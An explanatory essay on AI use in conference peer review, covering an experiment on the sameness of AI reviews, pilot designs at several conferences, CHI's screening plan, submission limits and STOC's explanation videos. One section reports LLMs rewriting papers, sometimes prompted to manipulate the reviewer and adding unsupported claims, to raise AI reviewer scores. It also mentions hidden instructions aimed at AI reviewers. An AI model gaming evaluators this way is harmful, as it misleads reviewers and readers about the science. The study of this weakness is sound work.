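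Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not write reviews because they fail to meet two minimum conditions. Their conditions are that the reviews must preserve the variety of opinions that a group of experts provides, and that authors must not be able to raise their scores without improving the science.

The researchers had GPT and Claude models review 60 papers from ICLR 2026. To measure how much the reviews varied, they converted each AI and human review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, then calculated how similar the lists were on a scale with a maximum of 1. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews.

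AI reviews of different papers also resembled each other more than human reviews did, with an average similarity of 0.65 for GPT-5.1 and 0.55 for Claude, compared with 0.47 for humans. This was partly because the models asked stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. The difference in similarity grew when the researchers compared only weaknesses and questions, so standard introductions do not fully explain it.

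The difference was much smaller in the reviews that ICLR 2026 received. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 if Pangram had labelled them fully AI-generated, and 0.467 otherwise. Real reviewers use different models and prompts and often add their own comments, while the experiment used a single prompt. A conference that ran one official system would be more like the experiment.

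Suppose each of three reviewers has a 40% chance of missing an error. All three will miss it 6.4% of the time if they work independently, but 40% of the time if they all rely on one model and repeat its mistakes. Adding one independent AI review with the same miss rate to three independent human reviews would reduce the chance that every review misses the error from 6.4% to about 2.6%. The argument about similarity is therefore strong against replacing human reviewers with one system, but much weaker against adding an AI review to human ones, as AAAI did.

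For the second condition, the researchers had an LLM rewrite the 60 papers automatically, for about 25 cents each. The LLM received each paper's source file and an AI review of it, but ran no new experiments. AI reviewers then scored the rewritten papers an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale.

This experiment used GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 to rewrite the papers, and those two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review them. With four prompts, this made 24 combinations, and the gain was statistically significant in nearly all of them. One prompt told the LLM to try to manipulate the reviewer, but the other prompts also produced gains.

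Most of the changes were to style, with more cautious words such as "may" and more emphatic ones such as "robust". In other changes, the LLM added interpretations that the experiments did not support. Human reviewers may also prefer a rewritten paper, and clearer writing is an improvement. Baumann and colleagues reply that no person checked these changes and that the LLM optimised them to suit an AI reviewer. They also found that rewriting made the papers more alike.

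A gain of 0.45 points could get a borderline paper accepted if AI scores counted towards the decision. AAAI's system gave no scores, so authors could not benefit directly. They might still receive a less critical review, but the experiment did not measure this. The finding that human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than AI scores did is also an argument against using AI scores, but not against letting an LLM look for errors.

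Baumann and colleagues discuss several objections to their position. One is that human reviewers are also biased and inconsistent. They answer that people's mistakes differ and partly cancel out, while a single model can make the same mistake about thousands of papers. Another objection is that models will improve. Newer models have since overtaken all the ones they tested, and might write more varied reviews or resist rewriting. Baumann and colleagues accept this, but still want to know who is accountable for a wrong review, and don't think likely improvements justify using a system that fails today.

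They think LLMs may be suitable for tasks whose results people can verify quickly, such as finding invented references. Before a conference uses a system more widely, they want the conference to test whether authors can manipulate it, measure its rate of false alarms, and publish the prompts and the model's version.

AAAI named its model but withheld the exact prompts so that authors could not tailor their papers or hidden instructions to them. However, outsiders need the prompts to look for biases in the system. A conference could publish its prompts after the decisions and change them the following year, or let a few independent researchers test the system in advance.

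### Experiments that keep the human review separate

Organisers of later experiments have been more careful about who sees the LLM's opinion. At EMNLP 2026, only authors saw the AI reviews, and only after they had replied to the human ones. They then rated the AI reviews for accuracy and relevance. The AI reviews could not affect decisions, and the experiment included only papers whose authors had agreed to take part. The most popular form of test in the survey of ICML reviewers also left that choice to authors.

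AISTATS 2027 gives every submission an AI review but restricts it to factual correctness. Human reviewers cannot see it while they write their own reviews. The call for papers said authors would receive the AI reviews on November 16, 2026, at the start of the reply period, which would let them use their replies to point out mistakes in those reviews. Reviewers and area chairs were to see the AI reviews only during the later discussion. This design answers much of the objection about variety, because the official tool cannot influence the first human reviews. It also uses the LLM to look for the kind of error that AAAI's system found most often, and not to judge significance, where that system was weakest.

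The arrangement gives authors one more review to answer. If that review contains a false claim about a proof, they must use part of their reply to refute it, because an area chair may otherwise believe it.

NeurIPS 2026 is testing the opposite arrangement, in which reviewers can consult an LLM while they form their opinions. Joydeep Biswas, who led AAAI's pilot, also leads this experiment. NeurIPS records participants' exchanges with the LLM, replacing names with random codes. The organisers could therefore see whether a reviewer asked about one equation or simply requested a list of weaknesses, which surveys and detectors cannot show reliably. The experiment covers the main track but not the evaluations and datasets track.

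### CHI's plan to screen papers with AI

CHI's organisers considered a tool that, unlike an AI review added to every paper, would reduce the number of papers people have to read. ACM CHI's *Papers Review Process* describes an "assisted desk reject" phase for 2027, in which an automated tool assesses each paper's originality, correctness, novelty, importance and clarity. If the assessment suggests that a paper may have no realistic chance of acceptance, an associate chair reads both and decides whether to send the paper to reviewers. Two more senior organisers must confirm a rejection.

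The plan drew criticism in August 2026. Crichton (2026) wrote on Mastodon that chairs would read AI-generated summaries to reject 40–50% of submissions. If CHI received as many papers as in 2026, that would mean about 2,700 to 3,400 rejections. A few hours later, Echtler (2026) asked the organisers to publish the rubric or prompt and to name the LLM.

Two days after these posts, the organisers published *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which lists the rubric tool as "not used in CHI 2027 peer review". But CHI's page on the review process describes the tool as part of the 2027 process. The organisers' post is probably the better guide because it deals specifically with the tools. It is unclear whether the criticism made the organisers change their plan.

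CHI kept three less controversial tools, which check whether a submission is complete, suggest reviewers, and flag papers that may break a rule or be clearly unsuitable. Cox and colleagues argue that these tools should be compared with the existing process, in which people also miss things, and that people and automated systems fail in different ways. They stress that no AI system decides whether to accept a paper.

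They also concede that promising "a human in the loop" isn't enough. With the rubric tool, for example, the associate chair would have made each decision, but the tool would have selected the papers that faced one. If it underrated an unconventional paper, the chair would have read that paper alongside a negative assessment, and if it overrated a weak paper, nobody would have considered rejecting it at this stage. Authors could also have had an LLM rewrite their papers to get past the tool. An incorrect AI review does less harm when the paper still receives several human reviews.

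### Limits on submissions

Conferences can also reduce the number of papers directly. STOC limits each author to five submissions for 2027. AISTATS limits each author to twelve, and to three if the author has never had a paper accepted at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS or AISTATS. AISTATS explains that every submission leads to at least three full reviews, a meta-review and a discussion, which together take several days of expert work.

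A limit on submissions per author is easy to enforce because organisers only have to count names. It applies whether or not an LLM wrote the papers. Someone who generates 40 papers in a month can submit only a few of them, and has a reason to choose the best.

Limits do little about growth in the number of authors, because newcomers who each submit one paper are within both conferences' limits. The limits also give people a reason to spread papers across several names. AISTATS makes this harder by forbidding changes to the author list after the abstract deadline and by using authors' OpenReview profiles to check their quotas. It may reject papers if a profile contains false information.

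The upper limits mainly affect people who lead large groups. Suppose Nadia supervises 15 students, each of whom has written a paper with her. At AISTATS, she can appear on only twelve of the papers. The other three students must wait, submit elsewhere or leave her name off, even if she contributed enough to be an author. At STOC, ten students would have this problem. Nadia loses little, but a student who needs a publication to graduate may be delayed by a year.

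AISTATS's lower limit for newcomers doesn't distinguish beginners from experts who publish elsewhere. A professor of statistics with 30 journal articles but no paper at the four listed conferences may submit at most three papers. This is odd for a conference that aims to bring statistics and machine learning together. Three papers are enough for most people, though, and the rule is milder than turning away papers without an experienced author.

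CHI requires each paper's authors to contribute four completed reviews, and may reject their papers if a named reviewer fails to deliver. Each paper that goes to full review needs at least three outside reviews besides the associate chair's, so CHI would have more reviews than it needed if every group of authors delivered, whereas ICLR's minimum of three per paper leaves a shortage. The work per person is heaviest for small groups. Four authors can write one review each, but someone who submits alone has to write all four, and people under this much pressure may be more tempted to let an LLM write their reviews.

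### Proof that authors understand their papers

STOC also requires each submission to include a video in which at least one author explains the paper and its contributions. STOC is worried about talks by people who cannot answer basic questions about results that an AI model found for them. The video need not be polished, and STOC won't publish it. Committee members still judge the paper itself, and may watch the video if they suspect that the authors don't understand what they submitted.

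STOC's video is meant to show that an author understands an argument now, whereas the version histories that NeurIPS demanded for position papers can show who came up with it. Someone who obtained a proof from an LLM and then studied it until every step was clear would satisfy STOC. That suits a conference that allows LLMs and wants good talks. The video is also one form of the assurance that Hullman and Siddiq ask conferences to provide in their pledge, the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*.

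A video is fairly weak evidence of understanding, because an author can read aloud a script written by an LLM. Only one author has to appear, so the others may not understand the paper at all. Recording an explanation takes little time compared with proving a theorem, but it is harder for people who are uncomfortable speaking English or have a speech impairment. A committee member who is already suspicious might take hesitation as a sign that the speaker doesn't understand the work.

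Authors would find it much harder to script answers to live questions. With 1,200 submissions or more, STOC's committee could not question every author, but it could question those whose papers it was about to accept.
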